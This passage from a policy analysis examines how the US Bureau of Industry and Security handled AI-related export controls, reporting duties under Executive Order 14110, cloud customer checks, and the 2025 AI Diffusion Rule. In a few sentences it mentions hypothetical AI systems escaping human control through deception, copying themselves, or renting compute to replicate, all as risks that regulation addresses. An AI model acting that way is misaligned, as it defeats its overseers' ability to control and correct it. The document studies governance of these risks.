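On 17 October 2023, BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800. It dropped the interconnect limit, so processing performance alone could subject a chip to control. It also began to measure performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its area, to catch smaller chips that buyers might combine. The government blacklisted the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and restricted sales to 21 countries, partly because it feared buyers there would pass chips on to China, as IET's *US to enforce new restrictions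 on China chips* reported. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the targets included chips that could "fuel breakthroughs in artificial intelligence". Stephen Nellis of Reuters linked the update to large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, but officials still cited military use as the danger. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, neither the original rule nor the revision restricted sales to China of the specialised memory chips that AI systems need. BIS added those later.

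### First reactions

Allen wrote that the United States had begun "strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry", and was doing so "with an intent to kill". He approved, calling the policy astutely targeted. He also took it as a sign that the administration believed claims about AI's power to transform the world and its importance for national security. Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of the AI commission's former chairman, supported his paper, so his approval isn't wholly independent of the people who had urged tighter controls.

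Others used similar language with less enthusiasm. New Left Review's *Circuits of War* quotes the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf, who called the controls "an act of economic warfare" that would have huge geopolitical consequences. In 2023, The New York Times' *The Sunday Read* called the rule a declaration of economic war on China, and all the more remarkable because the bureau that issued it was so obscure. These writers disagreed about whether the policy was wise, but all saw it as a move against China.

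Much of the early argument was about whether the controls would work. Critics said that Chinese chip designers had struggled because they couldn't win customers from Nvidia, and that Washington had just given them those customers. Allen replied that this would be a good objection to a ban on chip sales alone, but the rule also blocked access to the equipment and foreign factories that Chinese designers would need. Rasser and Wolf considered the objection that the United States was acting too soon. The compute needed to train a leading model was doubling about every ten months, so a later ban might hurt China more. They answered that such trends are hard to forecast, and that researchers were already looking for methods that need less compute.

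People worried about AI risk had their own version of the argument about leverage. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a week after the rule, Stephen Clare (as poppinfresh, 2022) asked how the controls would affect the chance of a global catastrophe. He thought that separating the two economies could plausibly make war more likely, because war would then disrupt less trade. But the controls could also make war less likely, if the dangerous moment is when one power overtakes another and the controls delay it. He also worried about their effect on cooperation over pandemics and climate change.

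The replies were divided. One commenter, aogara, expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years. Aogara saw some benefit in that, since OpenAI and DeepMind had invested in safety and aogara knew of no major Chinese group with the same concerns. But aogara also thought the United States was giving up a way to press China to adopt safety standards, because a country that no longer buys American chips has less to lose. Another commenter, ofer, doubted that China cared less about the risk, citing the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence and warned against a "malicious AI race". BIS later put that academy on the Entity List. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught students at a Chinese university, predicted that the rule would convince China that it was in an arms race and lead it to invest more.

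Eighteen comments on one website are a small sample, especially since several were about a paywall link and most were written within days of the controls. The commenters mostly weighed the benefit of slowing China against the risk of making it more hostile. None suggested that the US government could use its control over chips to oversee American laboratories. Later works, such as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treated the controls as a precedent.

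### Did the rivalry begin at BIS?

The rivalry framing came before BIS's first safety task. Sullivan spoke of systemic rivalry in July 2021, and Estevez traced the policy back to the first Trump administration. BIS received its first AI assignment with a safety purpose on 30 October 2023, thirteen days after it revised the chip rule.

Safety is harder to rule out as a motive for the 2022 decision, given Jason Matheny's background in research on existential risk. But Charles He, another commenter on Clare's post, thought it very unlikely that worries about transformative AI had even partly motivated the rule. Transformer's chronology lends his view some support. In that account, key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, when the controls were already in force.

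The evidence also suggests that the framing originated above the bureau, though BIS contributed more than formal approval. It had been blacklisting Chinese supercomputer centres over suspected nuclear weapons work since 2015, and the 2022 rule reused those cases and their legal arguments. This fits Allison's account, in which leaders choose from what their organisations already know how to do. The White House wanted the largest possible lead in chips, and BIS had seven years of files on Chinese military computing to help justify it. When Biden asked the bureau the following autumn to collect information about American AI models, it had no comparable experience.

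## The 2023 order on training reports and foreign cloud customers

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department two jobs that BIS ended up doing. One was to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make American developers report on their largest models. The other was to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to make American cloud companies report on foreign customers who trained such models. Both jobs came from the same president on the same day and went to the same bureau, so it is hard to attribute any difference between them to the choice of agency.

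In Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden assigned the reports to the Secretary of Commerce without mentioning BIS. The order did name the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI. The reports went to BIS because it already held the legal power to collect them. A 2012 order had delegated to the department the president's power to demand information from industry, and the department had passed it on to BIS. This fits Allison's account of how leaders rely on existing organisations.

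### What developers had to report

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an export-control term, but Biden's definition focused on danger. It covered general-purpose models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Examples included a model that made it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or nuclear weapons, and one that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

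BIS's October 2022 chip rule did not mention the danger of AI escaping human control, which can arise without a foreign enemy. A year later, the 2023 order required BIS to collect evidence of that danger from American companies.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them, since anyone with the weights can run the model. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws, often by acting as attackers. Until NIST finished its guidelines, those results had to include any tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence events, or copy itself.

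Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. This would have given BIS information that its licensing records lack, because those records don't cover chips that American companies buy and install in the United States.

The reporting duty gave BIS no power to delay or forbid anything. A company whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen would have had to tell the government, but could still have released the model.

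### The size of the thresholds

Biden set temporary thresholds and told the Commerce Department to replace them with its own. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered computing clusters that were in a single data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second.

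The cluster threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 10^15. The threshold was therefore about:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If the cluster runs at 40 percent of its maximum, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and a training run reaches the model threshold in:

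10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster that just met the cluster threshold could therefore reach the model threshold in about a month. A company with 25,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster. The biological threshold was far easier to reach, since 1,000 H100s running at the same 40 percent would pass it in about three days.

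Unlike the chip rule, the order counted all operations equally, whatever the bit length of the numbers. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so by the 8-bit count only about 50,000 of them would have reached the cluster threshold. In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule that clarified some of the counting. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and companies would ignore sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip some zeros. The proposal still didn't specify a bit length. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a company couldn't have avoided reporting just by splitting a cluster between neighbouring buildings.

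Compute is a rough guide to how dangerous an AI model is. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Egan and Heim (2023), who support thresholds, acknowledged in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that better algorithms let developers get the same results from less compute, and that some specialised models already raised concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much of it. They therefore wanted the government to review any threshold regularly.

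Biden required regular updates and told the Commerce Secretary to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and the Director of National Intelligence. Those three departments also review export licences with BIS. But Biden chose them, in an order about safety, so their involvement isn't evidence that BIS pulled the policy towards its usual partners.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

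The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. BIS began two days before the deadline, on 26 January 2024, by issuing a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later wrote that it had collected information on the subjects in the order, including model weights and red-teaming, but it didn't disclose the companies' names or number. The DPA forbids the government to publish such answers unless the president finds that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the survey revealed anything alarming, or whether BIS staff had the expertise to recognise it.

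BIS's speed supports the argument from necessity. The agency already had staff who surveyed American industries, and the White House budget office had already approved a general programme of such surveys. A new regulator would probably have spent the 90 days hiring staff.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed on 11 September 2024, would have made the survey a regular duty. It would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have covered universities and research centres as well as businesses.

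Each quarter, these people and organisations would have emailed BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Training included later fine-tuning as well as the main run. The emails would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. BIS would then have sent questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer, with seven more days if BIS wanted something clarified. Anyone who stopped doing such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before they could stop reporting.

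BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. At the time, the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly two months' work for one person, a very light burden for companies that spent tens of millions of dollars or more on a single training run.

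The proposal left out biological models, which BIS intended to cover in a separate survey. The order's lower threshold for those models was probably the provision that most clearly addressed a danger American developers could create at home.

### What BIS would have asked

The September proposal listed the subjects that BIS's questions had to cover, and the bureau could add others. Some of the subjects serve more than one purpose, but they can be sorted by the one they serve best:

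| Subject | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Red-team results and the developer's response to them | Safety |
| Other information about safety and reliability | Safety |
| Protection of training runs against attack | Security |
| Ownership, possession and protection of model weights | Security |
| Current and planned development of models | Industrial strength |
| Other activities or risks that concern national security | Open-ended |

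Security is the hardest to classify, because protecting American companies' model weights addresses both the worry that Chinese spies will steal them and the worry that someone might remove a dangerous model's safeguards. Plans for future training could show how strong the American industry is and also give a safety regulator early warning of a more capable model.

Nearly all of this came from the White House, because BIS copied the subjects from the order almost word for word. The bureau's ordinary surveys cover employment, supply chains, financial performance, competitive outlook and the effects of export controls, none of which was on the required list. If BIS's habits had reshaped the task, the list of questions would probably show it.

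The habits are much easier to see in the reasons BIS gave. It first cited manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, who use AI to make their equipment more accurate and efficient. It wrote that governments and industries around the world were putting AI into their defence systems, so American defence companies would have to do the same to "remain internationally competitive". It said the government needed to know how many companies were building advanced models, partly to decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development". That is a strange purpose for a reporting duty under an order on AI safety, since it implies that the reports could lead the government to speed up AI development.

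BIS then argued that defence needs justified collecting safety information. Military products that contained these models might behave unpredictably and cause "dangerous accidents", so the government needed to know how developers had tested the models. The models also had to withstand cyberattacks, or the government couldn't rely on them. Finally, the defence industry had to prepare for foreign adversaries and non-state actors who might use AI to develop weapons. BIS gave this last reason for collecting the red-team results, including tests of whether a model could replicate itself. A model that copies itself without permission has little to do with a foreign adversary, and the explanation reads like an attempt to fit the president's list into a law about defence.

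Even so, the proposal differed greatly from the October 2022 rule, in which the dangerous AI systems were Chinese weapons that worked as intended. Two years later BIS was writing about American systems that might fail and injure people, and it didn't mention China in the proposal. If the critics are right, a safety task should drift towards competition with China once BIS takes charge of it. BIS's stated reasons did move towards competition and defence, but its questions still covered the topics Biden had set.

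### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The defence argument mattered because opponents doubted that the DPA let the government require the reports. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised Biden for basing section 4.2 on a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defence. It said that concerns about much broader harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order.

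BIS answered this in its proposal by citing the DPA, which lets the president demand any information necessary or appropriate to administer it. This expressly includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defence. The Act defines national defence to include military programmes, energy production, space and homeland security. It also states that American industry's international competitiveness affects its ability to support defence. BIS concluded that it could study AI developers as it had studied other industries.

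The reply is strong for some of the questions. The government has an obvious defence reason to ask how often a model fails if the Pentagon is going to put it in a weapon. The reply is weaker for a company that sells only to consumers and finds that its model tries to deceive its testers. BIS could argue that such a model might later reach the defence industry, but by that reasoning almost any large American company could owe the government quarterly reports. The Mercatus Center's point about the order's broader aims is less damaging than it looks, because the reporting duty in section 4.2 covered security and dangerous capabilities, not discrimination or jobs.

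This dispute helps explain why BIS wrote so much about tanks and competitiveness. Its lawyers had to connect each question to defence because that is what the DPA is for. The Energy or Defense Department would have had to make much the same argument under the same law. A statute that let an agency collect safety information for its own sake would have made the argument unnecessary, but Congress hadn't passed one.

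### Foreign customers of American clouds

The effort to identify foreign cloud customers began before the 2023 order. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The order was meant to address foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked American targets from them, and moved to new servers before investigators could catch up.

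The department asked the public for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the information and communications technology programme, which handled the work, became part of its mission in 2022. The focus on foreigners therefore existed before the bureau took on the task.

Under Biden's order, cloud companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department whenever a foreign person used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to identify their own customers and report in the same way. Biden relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. In a message to Congress published as *House Document 118-75*, he described the new requirements as applying to "foreign persons" who used American cloud services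 and to foreign resellers.

On 29 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published one proposed rule covering both orders, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required cloud companies to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet address, partly to find out which customers were foreign. The companies would have had to verify only the foreign customers and any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. They would have had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed an account or last used it.

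An American who rented the same computers for the same purpose would not have faced an identity check unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. BIS's reason was that the 2021 order "addresses threats to U.S. IaaS products and services by foreign malicious cyber actors". IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the industry's term for rented computing. The rule also did not cover foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies.

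The rule was looser on foreign training runs than the order's DPA provisions were on American ones. Under the DPA, a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the size of the cluster. Until BIS set its own conditions, a cloud company had to report a foreign customer's model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Under these interim conditions, a model trained for four months on 25,000 H100s would have had to be reported if its developer was American, but not if the developer was a foreign cloud customer.

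The reports on foreigners were also less detailed. They had to show that a training run existed and who was behind it, but didn't have to include red-team results or safety measures. If both rules had taken effect, BIS would have known more about the dangers of an American model than of a foreign model trained on American computers. One would expect the opposite from a bureau that cared only about foreign rivals, though BIS could demand much more from a company under American law than from a foreign customer of a cloud firm.

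Unlike the DPA task, the cloud rule gave the government the power to block customers. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could have restricted or banned accounts linked to a particular foreign person, or to a country with many malicious users. Companies that broke the rule risked civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. Estevez said in a statement reported by FedScoop that the rule put "foreign malicious cyber actors on notice".

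BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The range was so wide because BIS didn't know how many telecommunications firms resold cloud services. Industry was unenthusiastic about the rule. The think tank ITIF, in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the aim of keeping hackers off American clouds but expected the rule to be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American providers less competitive. Some commenters had already warned in 2021 that skilled hackers would get around identity checks.

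### A customer check that included Americans

Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a different plan in the same month as Biden's order. They proposed that companies selling large amounts of compute follow "know your customer" rules like those under which banks verify clients and report suspicious ones.

Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered fewer customers than BIS's rule, because it started only at the compute needed to train a model such as GPT-4, which had cost an estimated $50 million. But it would have covered Americans too. Cloud companies already track how many hours each customer uses each type of chip for billing, so they could estimate a customer's total compute without looking at its code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer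 that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

Egan and Heim wanted to stop Chinese military organisations from renting chips that they couldn't legally buy, and to lay the groundwork for safety rules in the United States. In July 2023, leading American AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House about safety and security. If the government later made such promises mandatory, a cloud company could check that a developer was keeping them before it supplied the compute. Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tried to rent more computers to copy itself, which would be harder if every customer had to be a legitimate legal entity.

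Much of the plan still concerned foreign rivals. Cloud companies would report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile, and many of the suggested warning signs were links to a country of concern, such as a board with significant ties to it or large flows of data to or from it. Others were unrelated to nationality, such as unexplained funding or a request for far more compute than the leading models needed. Officials could therefore have used one set of checks both for competition with China and for safety at home.

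Egan and Heim proposed a new Commerce Department unit to regulate AI, drawing on BIS, NIST and the Treasury's financial crime agency, rather than give BIS the whole job. They worried about enforcement because of what had happened in banking. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Bank customers also learned to split their money into amounts just below the reporting limit, and developers might split their training between cloud companies in the same way. The president's budget proposal for 2024 included $229 million for the financial crime agency, more than BIS's entire funding that year. Checking a handful of AI developers would cost far less than policing the world's largest financial system, but BIS would have had little money to spare for it.

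Finding the legal authority was harder. Egan and Heim suggested starting from Trump's 2021 order and asking for a new order if that wasn't enough. They thought the government would probably need additional authority to reach companies that train on their own chips. Trump's order rested on IEEPA, which covers transactions with a foreign element, so the order was a poor basis for checking an American company that rents computers from another American company. Biden could have tried to reach those customers through the DPA, but in section 4.2 he used it only to require reports from developers and the owners of clusters.

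### One bureau under two laws

The DPA let BIS do some safety work inside the United States, while IEEPA limited the bureau's cloud rule to foreigners. In 2024, BIS questioned American companies about their models, which shows that it could at least ask about dangers at home when it had a different law and clear instructions from the president. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, that an export-control agency can't recognize a domestic danger.

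The comparison isn't perfect, because the BIS office that surveys strategic industries handled the reports, while the bureau's communications technology programme handled the cloud rule. Biden also wanted different things from them, so the difference in framing didn't come only from the law. If he had asked BIS to study American cloud customers under the DPA, the bureau might have done that as readily.

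How BIS would have used the answers is less certain. It employed few people who could judge a red-team report, and section 4.2 didn't specify what should happen if a report was alarming. The AI Safety Institute, elsewhere in the department, had more of the right expertise but relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing. Since BIS could compel companies to answer, the reports would have been most useful if it had worked closely with the institute to interpret them.

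### The revocation and what remains

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). BIS hadn't finished the reporting rule, so its opponents never had a final version to challenge in court. The entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as a proposal never made final.

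The DPA didn't change, and BIS kept its power to survey industry. Trump could have told the bureau to keep questioning AI developers, and in principle BIS could have proposed another survey on its own. The new surveys it reported for fiscal 2025 covered munitions and chemical suppliers. This suggests that the safety work had depended on Biden's instructions and hadn't become one of the bureau's own priorities. But BIS had been doing the safety work for barely a year, which isn't long for a new routine to take hold. Several states later wrote reporting duties for AI developers into their own laws, which a president can't revoke by executive order.

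The cloud proposal had a firmer legal basis, because much of it rested on Trump's own order of 2021. The revocation removed the authority for the part that concerned AI, the reports on foreign training runs, and for the requirements on foreign resellers. The basic duty to verify foreign customers and the power to ban some of them still had legal authority. The emergency over cyberattacks also continued, and in June 2025 Trump amended the 2015 order behind it (Federal Register, 2025). The part of the proposal about hackers could therefore have gone ahead.

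BIS has not finalised that either. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists it as proposed but not enacted. The bureau returned to cloud computing in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to AI chips, which again dealt with the foreign use of American technology.

Trump returned to the oversight of American models in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the order's tasks resembled those in Biden's, but developers' participation is voluntary. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess the most advanced models. The final order shortened that period and expressly ruled out requiring companies to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model.

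## The 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports and model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for favoured buyers. It also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. BIS decided which models to control using a threshold of 10^26 training operations, the same number it had earlier used to decide which American developers to question about dangerous models.

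The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Nobody saw it work in practice, so the evidence is mostly its text and the reactions to it.

### Three groups of countries

The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), named 18 favoured destinations besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy unlimited chips for use there after signing a certificate promising not to pass them on.

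The rule was strictest for Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. By default, BIS would refuse licences for exports to these destinations.

Every other country was in a middle group with limited access. TrendForce lists India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in this group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the favoured list. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle group, as was Yemen.

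The rule also treated companies according to where their ultimate parent was based. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, which would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

### One country's allocation

BIS gave each middle-group country an allocation of 790,000,000 units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. This is the score from the 2022 chip controls, speed multiplied by bit length. At its 16-bit speed, Nvidia's H100 scores:

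989 × 16 = 15,824

The allocation was therefore enough for:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The think tank CSIS reached almost the same figure, 49,901, according to TrendForce. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, and refuse them afterwards. Some purchases didn't count towards it:

| Buyer | Limit in processing performance | Approximate number of H100s |
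|---|---|---|
| Company based and buying in a favoured destination | None | No limit |
| Single buyer in the middle group, small orders | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Middle-group country | 790 million through 2027 | 50,000 |
| Middle-group country whose government gave assurances | Up to 1.58 billion through 2027 | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country | 5.064 billion by 2027 | 320,000 |

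A country that ran its whole basic allocation as one cluster, at 40 percent of maximum speed, could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The cap was therefore high enough for a middle-group country to train a model as large as those the rule controlled. A buyer using only one year's small orders would have needed more than four and a half years.

But a chip twice as fast as the H100 would have used up the allocation twice as quickly. CSIS warned that the caps might effectively shrink as hardware improved. BIS had applied to friendly countries a milder version of the fixed limits it placed on China in 2022, although it planned to review the allocations for later years each year.

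### Approved data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become approved operators, or "validated end users". Those based in the United States or a favoured destination could seek universal status, which covered data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries. Companies with this status could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the favoured destinations, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

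These percentages favoured the largest companies. An operator with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in India, while one with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there.

Companies based outside the embargoed countries could seek national status, which let them build in one country at a time. The limit for a company with this status started at about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose every quarter until it reached 320,000 in 2027.

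In return, operators had to meet strict security conditions. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. Outside assessors had to certify each year that the data centre met the US government's high-security standard for cloud services.

BIS required operators to keep controlled model weights on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to limit how fast information could leave through any connection to the weights. A model's weights are a very large file, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to narrow uses, such as answering queries.

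Operators also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from companies based in China and the other embargoed countries, report joint ventures with those companies, and have no ties to those countries' armed forces. They had to prevent uses that enabled repression or human rights abuses.

Operators had to tell BIS twice a year how many chips they had, including those in the United States. These reports would have started to fill the gap in BIS's records of domestic chips, but only for companies that sought approval.

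### The control on model weights

The rule applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10^26 operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) calls them certain advanced closed-weight models. A company needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default if the recipient's parent company was based outside the United States and the 18 favoured destinations. However, companies based inside that group could move weights without a licence, even to a data centre in a middle-group country, if the data centre met the main security conditions. They could also let their regular foreign employees work with the weights.

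BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend this control to models made abroad. If a French company had trained such a model in France on H100s, American export law would have applied to the weights because American-controlled chips produced them.

The rule also warned cloud companies about training controlled models for customers based outside the favoured group. The customer might later take the weights abroad, so the company had to ask about the customer's plans. This applied even if the training took place in the United States, which gave BIS some of the influence over foreign cloud customers that it had sought in its unfinished 2024 proposal.

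BIS exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. It saw little point in restricting a capability that was already available, so it also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

The rule didn't require developers to test their models, tell the government about any dangers they found, or fix them. Suppose a developer had found that its model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. It would have needed a licence to send the weights to a Swiss bank, and BIS would probably have refused. But it could have sold the bank access to the model over the internet, or published the weights for everyone, including the Chinese army.

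The exemption for published weights is the hardest part of the rule to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can't take them back. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication, and that the constitutional protection of code as speech is a barrier to restricting them beforehand. These obstacles may explain why BIS avoided the problem, but the rule still left published weights uncontrolled.

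### The administration's reasons

The White House published a fact sheet with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that put American leadership first. Officials called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". They also cited misuse as a reason, warning that "in the wrong hands" powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or run mass surveillance. They said countries of concern were already using AI, including American AI, in these ways. The security conditions were meant to prevent theft, or "illicit adversary access" to model weights.

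Of the reasons the White House gave for the Diffusion rule, preventing misuse is the closest to a safety concern. The White House presented misuse mainly as something foreign adversaries might do, and it didn't mention loss of human control. Biden's 2023 order had covered loss of control, and had applied the concern about misuse to American developers.

The reasons for the rule also conflicted. Selling fewer chips abroad was the best way to prevent misuse, but making foreign countries rely on American AI required selling more. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as an attempt to balance "multiple, often competing variables", including the risk that middlemen would pass chips on to China. The country caps make sense as a compromise between these aims. A safety regulator would have had less reason to set them, because an accident is no more likely in a data centre in Switzerland,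 which was capped, than in one in Sweden, which was not.

### Safety measure or wider rivalry?

The rule could still have made AI safer, because protecting weights from theft reduces a danger whether the thief works for China or a criminal gang. The rule also barred approved operators from training controlled models outside the United States and the 18 favoured destinations without permission from BIS. This would have kept the most advanced training in fewer places, so fewer governments would have had to enforce a later agreement on safety.

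But these benefits depended on someone else regulating the models. Physical security protects a dangerous model from thieves but does not make it less dangerous to its users. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, five days after the Diffusion rule appeared in the Federal Register. If the rule had taken full effect, BIS would have been protecting the weights of the largest American models while their developers had no federal duty to report how they had tested them.

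More of the rule's text fits the reading that it extended the rivalry with China to partner countries. To double its chip allocation, a middle-group government had to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. Its companies had to give up some Chinese equipment to become approved operators. In effect, BIS offered these countries more chips for distancing themselves from China, but nothing for testing models or reporting accidents.

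Export law doesn't fully explain why the rule didn't require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before sending its weights abroad. BIS can attach conditions to exports, and it did require operators to guard against human rights abuses. The broad foreign-policy clause of the Export Control Reform Act arguably allowed it to require testing too. The omission therefore looks at least partly like a choice, though it isn't clear whether the White House or BIS made it. Developers could also have easily avoided a testing requirement by keeping the weights at home and selling access to the model online.

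### Reactions from allies, companies and researchers

On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected that the rule restricted some EU members' access to chips. They argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They objected to how the rule classified those members, but accepted the idea that Washington should keep advanced technology from hostile countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from both industry and American partners by May 2025.

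Nvidia was the most prominent company to oppose the rule, according to Kharon. It had an obvious interest in doing so because the rule limited its sales in well over 100 countries.

CSIS wrote that the rule might be the most ambitious exercise of "technological statecraft" in modern history. It contrasted the original "simple line drawn around China" with a system that set how many chips a country could import, where companies could install them and how they had to protect them. The rule greatly expanded the work of a bureau that had about as many people writing rules and reviewing licences as in 2013.

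### The rescission

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon reported BIS's argument that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules* quoted a BIS statement that called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one that "ensures American AI dominance". Biden's White House had defended the rule as a way to keep America ahead, and Trump's officials attacked it for failing to do so, but neither side argued about whether American models were safe.

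BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time. They covered chips for training AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and the legal risks of dealing in China's own advanced chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Kharon concluded that the administration was "taking narrower aim at China's access in particular".

This reversal is fairly strong evidence against the idea that BIS's staff and routines determine its policy. In January the bureau defended the rule as necessary to national security, and four months later it called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Allison's theory predicts that an organisation will change slowly, but BIS changed its position on how to treat partner countries as soon as the new president's appointees told it to.

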